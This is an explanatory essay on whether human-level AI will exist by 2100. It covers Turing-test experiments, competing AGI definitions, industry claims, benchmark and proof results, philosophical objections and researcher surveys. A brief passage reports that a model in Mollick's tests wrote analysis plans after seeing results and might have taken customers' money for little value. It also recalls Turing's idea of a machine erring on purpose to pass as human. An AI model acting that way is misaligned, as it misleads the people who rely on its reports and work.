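# Whether human-level artificial intelligence will be invented by 2100, and what it will be called

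## What the question asks

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that could do roughly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Since before the field was named "artificial intelligence" in 1955, some researchers have wanted a machine that can move from one kind of problem to another, as a person can. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question more pressing because a single model can write a poem, correct a contract and work on a proof.

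Asking whether human-level artificial intelligence will be invented by 2100, and what people will call it, combines three questions: whether anybody will build it, by what year, and whether people will accept it as intelligent once it exists. The last question hardly comes up with most inventions. Few people who used an early telephone doubted that it was one. But people could still disagree about whether a machine is intelligent after it has been built.

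### Turing's two predictions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started with the question "Can machines think?" and, within a paragraph, replaced it with a game. He pointed out that if ordinary usage settles what "think" means, the way to answer the question is to run a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

Three people play the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Most researchers today run a simpler version, in which an interrogator questions one person and one machine and must pick out the person. Typing hides voices and bodies, so that only intellectual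 abilities count. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 plus 70764. The player answering takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing seems to have included the error deliberately, since he argues later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to avoid giving itself away.

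Turing then made two predictions. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. An interrogator who guessed would be wrong half the time, so a machine can reach Turing's mark and still be fairly easy to tell from a person. He also predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), a paper on the imitation game as a thought experiment, also counts these as two predictions, and they need separate checking. Anyone with volunteers and a chat window can test the first,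 which is about performance. The second is about how people use words, and it could come true because they had grown careless with the word "thinking", even if no machine had played the game well.

Turing's prediction about performance came true about two decades late. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the programs entered in the annual Loebner Prize competition were nowhere near his standard at the end of the century. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that some versions of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did reach the 30 per cent mark. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen had people talk to a single partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans 67 per cent.

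The experiment closest to what Turing described came a year later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They were therefore right in 27 per cent of games, and Turing had predicted at most 70 per cent. Without the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36 per cent of the time, which is below chance but still meets Turing's prediction. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that the experimenters included as a check, was picked 23 per cent of the time.

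Turing's 1950 forecast gave a date for passing one version of his test, with five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent limit on correct identifications, not a date for thinking machines in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both numbers as adjustable settings of the test. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. That would mean 2052 or later. He may have changed his mind in two years, but the simpler explanation is that he was talking about a harder test.

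The prediction about words is harder to score. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) splits it into two parts, following Turing's mention of both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion". He thinks the use of words has changed, since people talk to these systems every day, take advice from them and even keep them as companions, but that educated opinion has not yet changed. His evidence about educated opinion is a bit thin. He cites a 2024 article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which predates the GPT-4.5 experiment. He also says educated people have not accepted that a machine has passed the test, which isn't quite what Turing predicted they would accept. A survey would be better evidence, because although Turing was right that polls can't establish whether machines think, they could check his prediction about how people would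 talk.

### How building and recognition come apart

Even if somebody builds a machine of human-level ability, people might not call it intelligent. One reason is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer asks a friend when AI will reach humanlike intelligence. The friend answers that it already has, because most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. That can't be tested, and people in 1995 might have changed their minds after using the systems for a month. Mitchell wrote in *Science* that the Turing test is likely to become "yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted on the blog *What I Read*, 2024).

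People could also miss an intelligent machine because its intelligence is unfamiliar. Turing raised this objection himself. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, even though he can think, and a machine that thinks very differently from a man might fail for the same sort of reason. Turing called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine does play the game well. That is a fair answer for machines that play well, but it doesn't cover those that fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. However clever it was, it would fail if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine, because it would answer truthfully.

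The opposite mismatch, recognition without the ability, has already happened on a small scale. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy who knew little about the local culture, fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, leading to claims that it had "passed the Turing test". The trial was far too small to show how an average interrogator would do, and nobody now offers the program as an example of machine intelligence. ELIZA's 23 per cent is odder, because it comes from people who had encountered modern chatbots. Many of them told Jones and Bergen that they had judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect an AI to behave like that.

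Turing also described intelligence as an "emotional concept". Proudfoot argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that he meant roughly that whether a thing is intelligent depends in part on how observers respond to it, somewhat as whether a joke is funny depends on people laughing. On her reading, a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. If so, being intelligent consists partly in being recognised as intelligent, and whether human-level AI has been invented is not entirely separate from what people call it. The two questions are still distinct, because only the response of someone who has questioned the machine properly counts, so what newspapers or company directors call it in a given year could still be wrong.

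### What the machine is supposed to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with roughly human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. People disagree about how close to human ability the machine must come and how wide the range must be. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is a much more demanding standard, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many people would call a machine as capable as an ordinary office worker AGI, but it would fall far short of HLMI. Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

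These terms mix up how many things a machine can do with how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He also quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up AGI in the 1990s, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point". If Goertzel is right, nothing special might happen when a machine passes that level, and it might do so in mathematics years before it does in plumbing.

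Public announcements rarely say which threshold the speaker has in mind. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man tied his statement to a particular definition or test. The same thing happened two months later with "superintelligence", a stronger term. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Musk wrote on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. Within hours the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out, in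 a reply reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, something most seventeen-year-olds learn in twenty hours of practice. His objection didn't depend on whether the proof was correct, because he and Musk had different standards for superintelligence.

### How to read a forecast

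Many predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are hard to use as forecasts because they come without probabilities. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. His estimate has moved earlier, but without a probability, readers can't tell whether he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2029.

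A proper forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a given date. For example, an imaginary forecaster, Vera, might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, 40 per cent by 2050, 50 per cent by 2060 and 80 per cent by 2100. Her median year is 2060, because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by then. She also sees a 40 per cent chance that it will exist by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance that it won't exist by 2100, so her median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2060.

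Some surveys instead ask for a conditional forecast, which assumes that something else is true. If a survey asks Vera when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives by 2100, she sets aside the 20 per cent of cases in which it doesn't and divides her probability for each earlier date by 0.8. Suppose a second invented forecaster, Tom, gives half Vera's probability for every date.

| By the end of | Vera | Tom | Either of them, assuming arrival by 2100 |
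|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 2050 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 2100 | 80% | 40% | 100% |

Vera's conditional median is 2050, ten years earlier than her plain median, although her beliefs are the same in both cases. Tom's conditional median is also 2050, but he thinks it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by 2100, so he has no plain median this century. A headline that gave his conditional median without the condition could make readers think he expects AGI by 2050.

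A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Turing's prediction about the game had fairly good criteria. He specified a time limit, a percentage and an approximate date, but not how many games to play or who counts as an average interrogator. His prediction about words had only the date, which is largely why people can still argue about whether it came true.

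### Four views

Views on this question fall roughly into four camps. Some people hold that human-level AI already exists but has not been acknowledged. Others think it doesn't exist yet but will arrive before 2100. A third camp expects that it will not arrive by then, or at least not by present methods. A fourth denies that there is any single invention to wait for, because machines gain different abilities at different times and no one ability marks the arrival of human-level AI.

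## The view that it is already here

People who think human-level AI already exists argue that everyone else's standard is too high. They rarely claim that machines match the cleverest humans. An ordinary person can't prove theorems, knows little law and often misremembers things, yet nobody doubts that this person has general intelligence. If a language model can handle as many kinds of problem about as well, they see no good reason to deny that it has general intelligence too.

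### The argument from language

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made an early version of the claim in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Musser reports that they made it because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Like a chess program, a language model trains on a single task, which is to predict the next word in a passage of text. But Agüera y Arcas thinks this task is special, because a model can't do it well with grammar alone. To continue the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a model needs to have learned something about glass and stone. He says "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains much wider abilities along the way.

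One difficulty is that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still be able to do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can now call on other programs where they are weak. That may be right, but it concerns the range of things the models can do, and even the first large language models met his standard. Whether machines match human ability also depends on how well they do those things.

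### The *Nature* comment

Four academics at the University of California San Diego took on both in February 2026, in a comment for the journal *Nature* with the title *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiments with Cameron Jones, although both work at the same university.)

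They informally define general intelligence as the ability to "do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. They don't say exactly how much of each is enough and, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They work from clear cases instead, counting people as generally intelligent but not a pocket calculator, however good it is at sums.

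Next they reject requirements that people don't meet. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, explains that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, be hopeless at some tasks, and work quite differently from a human brain, and that it doesn't have to be superintelligent. Chen thinks the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

The four think it is fair to judge machines' intelligence as people judge each other's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the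 best language models had reached the expert tier by early 2026. They don't think a machine has to reach the superhuman tier, since hardly any human does. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

They answer the standard objections mostly by pointing to a person, or something like a person, with the same limitation. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Models don't set their own goals, but an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still seem intelligent. Models also need far more data than a child does, but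 a chess master who trained for ten years can play as well as one who trained for one. To critics who say that models have no inner picture of the world, the four reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

The reply about errors is sound, since humans make mistakes too and a machine's errors therefore don't disqualify it on their own. The reply about bodies is weaker. In the discussion under the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to count the human tasks that involve moving around. Will Conner, in the same discussion, thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when it meets a new situation, and the comparison with an oracle is not much of an argument against that. The chess master example doesn't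 seem to address the critics' worry either. Two players may be equally good at chess, but someone who can learn an unfamiliar game in a week has an ability that someone who needs ten years lacks, and many people would say that this ability is general intelligence.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and notes that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a reader could agree that language models have general intelligence in a sense that calculators don't, and still deny that the models are AGI, which to many people now suggests a machine that could take over most jobs.

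### What the industry claimed

Companies and investors made looser claims. Early in 2026 the investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and announced that it was here, while admitting that the definition was imprecise and wouldn't settle any philosophical debates. Briggs replies in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that a straight line fitted to data can also "figure out" a value for a new case, and nobody thinks the line is intelligent. He is critical of language models in general, but he is right that Sequoia's definition sets no minimum level of ability.

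Jensen Huang of Nvidia made his first claim in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman suggested that an AI able to run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars would count as AGI, and Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Geo News (2026) reported that he was picturing an AI agent that makes something like a short-lived app with millions of users, which is much less than running a company. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

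In September, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra, and this time the press reported no caveat. The Free Press Journal noted that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. Huang's financial interest in selling those systems is a reason to want better evidence than his word.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). This was more careful than the headlines suggested. He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

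None of these statements came with a test that the model could have failed, so anyone defending them has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Passing for human

The evidence for the lowest of the *Nature* comment's tiers is now fairly good. Jones and Bergen published their Turing-test experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with a persona and 36 per cent without one. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent with the same persona and 38 per cent without it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model used as a baseline, won 21 per cent, slightly fewer than ELIZA.

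Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMa won the same share as it had in five-minute games, so the extra time doesn't seem to have helped interrogators against it. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so it is unclear which made the difference.

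*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the original design because interrogators got worse at spotting the AI over time, which is odd in a well-run test. It cites another experiment in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten, and it calls for longer conversations with voice and video. The fifteen-minute games were longer but still typed, and a model that can pass in text might well fail on a video call.

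A bigger problem with using the experiment as evidence of intelligence is what it measures. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tended to judge whoever made small typos or didn't know something to be human, so a model did better by hiding how much it knew. Benjamin Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out how on their own, since their win rates dropped sharply without the persona.

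### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a test of thinking. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. When the Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

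The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that shows it the puzzle and passes on its moves. The Foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it. The higher score comes from a harness that lets Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, roughly the material a model keeps in view during a long session. Brockman wrote that the benchmark was "now saturated", but this is true only of the higher score.

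The 62.7 per cent score is the better one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because both are tested with the same harness. For judging whether a machine can do what people do, it is also reasonable to use the 99.9 per cent score, since people keep track of what they have already tried and it would be strange to forbid a machine to do so. But that score measures Astra together with OpenAI's software, and the combination might suit these puzzles better than it suits other unfamiliar problems.

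The Foundation called Astra "meaningful progress" but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, roughly how efficiently a system adapts to something new. Even so, scores rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models can only repeat what they have read.

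### A proof too long to read

In November 2026, machines came close to the superhuman tier described in the *Nature* comment. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those mathematicians regard as trivial, has a real part of one half. Because this function is closely tied to the prime numbers, knowing that the hypothesis is true tells mathematicians how accurately they can estimate the way primes thin out along the number line.

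When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. Nobody could read that much code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives reasons to trust the software's check. A small piece of Lean, the kernel, checks the logic, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel also follows strict rules rather than the statistical methods of a language model, so the proof is not simply being checked by another chatbot.

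The checking took about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean's kernel can only confirm that the code proves the theorem as stated, so someone also had to confirm that the stated theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the checkers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement was identical to the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own record of the checks. He found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

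The result also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right. Human understanding of the proof is still missing. By late November there was a version of only about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits it to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits it to Anthropic using Claude. Readable explanations had begun to appear, but traditional peer review was far behind.

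It is less certain how much of this work Claude did. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, and admits that he hasn't fully mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof. Claude presumably did much of the work on those parts. Still, this is Alpöge's own account, he works for the company that sells Claude, and Lean can check the proof but not how he found it.

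The proof is strong evidence of depth. It also counts against the old charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because mathematics is unusual in that a computer can detect a model's errors with certainty. Results from the same month in other fields are less secure. VentureBeat describes a theory of quantum gravity that a physicist developed with Astra as unverified and contested. Even in mathematics, when Anthropic released a proof about the difficulty of certain algebraic problems on 23 November, it noted that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the paper's claims.

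### Whether behaviour can settle it

Some philosophers would not be persuaded by any of this, because they deny that performance can show intelligence. In 1980 John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a thorough rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position, handling symbols by their form (syntax) without understanding their meaning (semantics).

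The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, leaving no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand. Some find it obvious that nothing in this situation understands Chinese, while others think a rulebook that could answer any question would have to be so complicated that they no longer trust their intuitions about it. Ali Hasan pointed out in the Daily Nous discussion that the *Nature* comment doesn't address Searle's argument on the point it needs to. If having a picture of the world requires only correct answers to what-if questions, then the man in the room has a picture of the Chinese speakers' world too, and the comment doesn't discuss this case.

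The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, uses this to attack the comment directly. He first objects that the definition is circular, since "cognitive" tasks are usually the ones that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too loose, because defining intelligence by what a system can do doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite.

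He then argues that computers are known to be imitations because of how they work. A stage magician's tricks may get better every year, but everyone knows they aren't real magic, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce it. In Feser's view computers are built to respond to the physical properties of symbols, so better programs only give more convincing illusions. *(He takes the terms "syntax" and "semantics" from Searle.)*

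The complaint about the definition seems fair. The comparison with magic is weaker, because it works only if we already know which methods can produce intelligence. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not meanings, yet people understand things. A commenter on Feser's post raised nearly this problem, asking how humans could learn what words mean through purely physical contact with each other. Feser can answer this because he holds that the human intellect isn't wholly material, but most people who doubt that machines think would not want to rely on that view.

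Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gave a version in the Daily Nous discussion that doesn't depend on any view about the soul. A table listing a good reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and what else we know about the thing matters. We know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built a language model to produce humanlike text. Maudlin compares judging intelligence by behaviour to judging fruit by its looks, which works well in a grocery shop until you hear that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

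This is the best of the philosophical objections, but it is weaker than Maudlin thinks. No such lookup table could exist, because it would be larger than the visible universe. A machine of realistic size that solves new problems must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin replies that language models prove only that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He is still right that identical behaviour from a person and a machine may justify different degrees of confidence that each is intelligent.

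If Searle and Feser are right, however, their argument rules out human-level machine intelligence of this kind in 2100 as firmly as in 2026. The argument also makes no difference to what the machines can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as correct if nothing in Claude understood it. Another of Feser's readers asked him to name a behaviour that a computer will never manage because it lacks intelligence, and the argument as he states it doesn't supply one.

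### What may still be missing

Other critics accept that a machine could be intelligent but say that today's machines lack something. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks they lack efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet. It would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. That may be a good goal for engineers, but no human meets it either, and Chen and his colleagues complain about this kind of demand.

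Ben Goertzel tried Astra in September and found that it did only what he could have done himself, but faster. By most standards, a machine that could do whatever Goertzel does, and faster, would be human-level, so his objection depends on his other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark. The Riemann proof makes that complaint harder to defend than it was in September, but doesn't refute it, because a person chose the direction and there is so little record of what Claude contributed.

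Walsh's doubt is simpler. He told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Researchers call it jaggedness when a system beats experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy.

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 counts as AGI. He took AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he admits, most actual jobs. His answer was "almost", or what he calls jagged AGI.

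Mollick gave the model a range of tasks, mostly from a short prompt. It turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a console with six games, although he could find no public instructions for doing this. After reading public agendas from 201 city and county governments, it planned a business that would alert equipment sellers to park and water projects. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. The model also wrote a research paper on the effects of changing company registration fees, estimating that registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. He judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

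The failures differed from the made-up facts people used to complain about. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. It didn't preregister the study properly, and it wrote some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results. When Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Each time, the model could fix the problem within minutes but hadn't detected it on its own. Mollick stopped the business before it started trading, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them little in return.

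Mollick picked the tasks, had early access to the model and knew that he was judging a machine, so another expert might have been harsher or kinder. But his verdict fits the rest of the evidence better than a plain yes or no does. Chen and his colleagues could reply that people's abilities are uneven too, and that many good researchers write papers that are far too long. But an expert is supposed to notice most of these flaws without help. Mollick spent less than an hour on the research paper, and by his own account no human had fully checked the results.

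## The view that it will arrive before 2100

Someone who agrees with Mollick that today's machines are almost at human level can still expect the remaining progress by 2100. The end of 2100 is seventy-four years after the end of 2026, about as long as the time since Turing's BBC discussion in 1952. People can expect human-level AI this century without thinking that current models are close to it, or even that language models are the right kind of machine. Most of the researchers and forecasters who have answered surveys on the question expect it by then.

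### What the surveys found

In 1972, the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled computer scientists on how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom ran a similar poll in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest series of surveys. Four times since 2016, they have asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the first results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, gives those from 2023. The newest survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads. Researchers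 answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has more recent answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute also ran a large tournament in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the table, "history" marks surveys that newer ones have replaced.

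| Year asked | Respondents | Event forecast | Result | Implied chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (history) | 67 British and American computer scientists | Machine intelligence at adult human level | Median answer 50 years, so about 2022 | No probability asked; at least half expected it by 2022 |
| 2012–13 (history) | 170 researchers | Machines able to do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | At least 90% |
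| 2016 (history) | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 | Over 50% |
| 2022 (history) | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by about 2060 | Over 50% |
| 2022, XPT (history) | Superforecasters (89 in the tournament) | The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists | 21% by 2050 | 75% |
| 2023 (history) | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Over 50% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Over 50% |
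| April–May 2026, LEAP | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Experts' median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 80% |

The HLMI rows give only a minimum probability for 2100, since a forecast that reaches 50 per cent in 2042 must be higher by then. The forecasts also assume that science continues without major disruption, such as from a world war or an economic collapse. The wording of the question matters a great deal too. When it was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the newest one, which puts the probability of arrival by 2100 close to 50 per cent.

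In eight years the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between the two. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some of the 2016 respondents answered again in 2019, their combined estimate had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Researchers who were new to the survey that year estimated 2060.

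In 2016 Grace's team averaged the respondents' probabilities and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Individual forecasts vary widely, so none of these combined dates is what a typical researcher believes. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, almost every combination of date and probability was roughly accepted by someone.

The respondents may also be unusually optimistic. For the newest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about one in ten replied. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this problem in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But this check can't detect a bias in who becomes an AI researcher, and people who think human-level AI is impossible are less likely to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such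 selection effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three conferences. The median respondent across all three gave even odds that AI could automate 99 per cent of paid human tasks by 2068. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences, which looks very much like a selection effect.

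The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that the newest AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. The surveys are decent evidence that people who know the field think arrival by 2100 is more likely than not, but poor evidence for any particular year.

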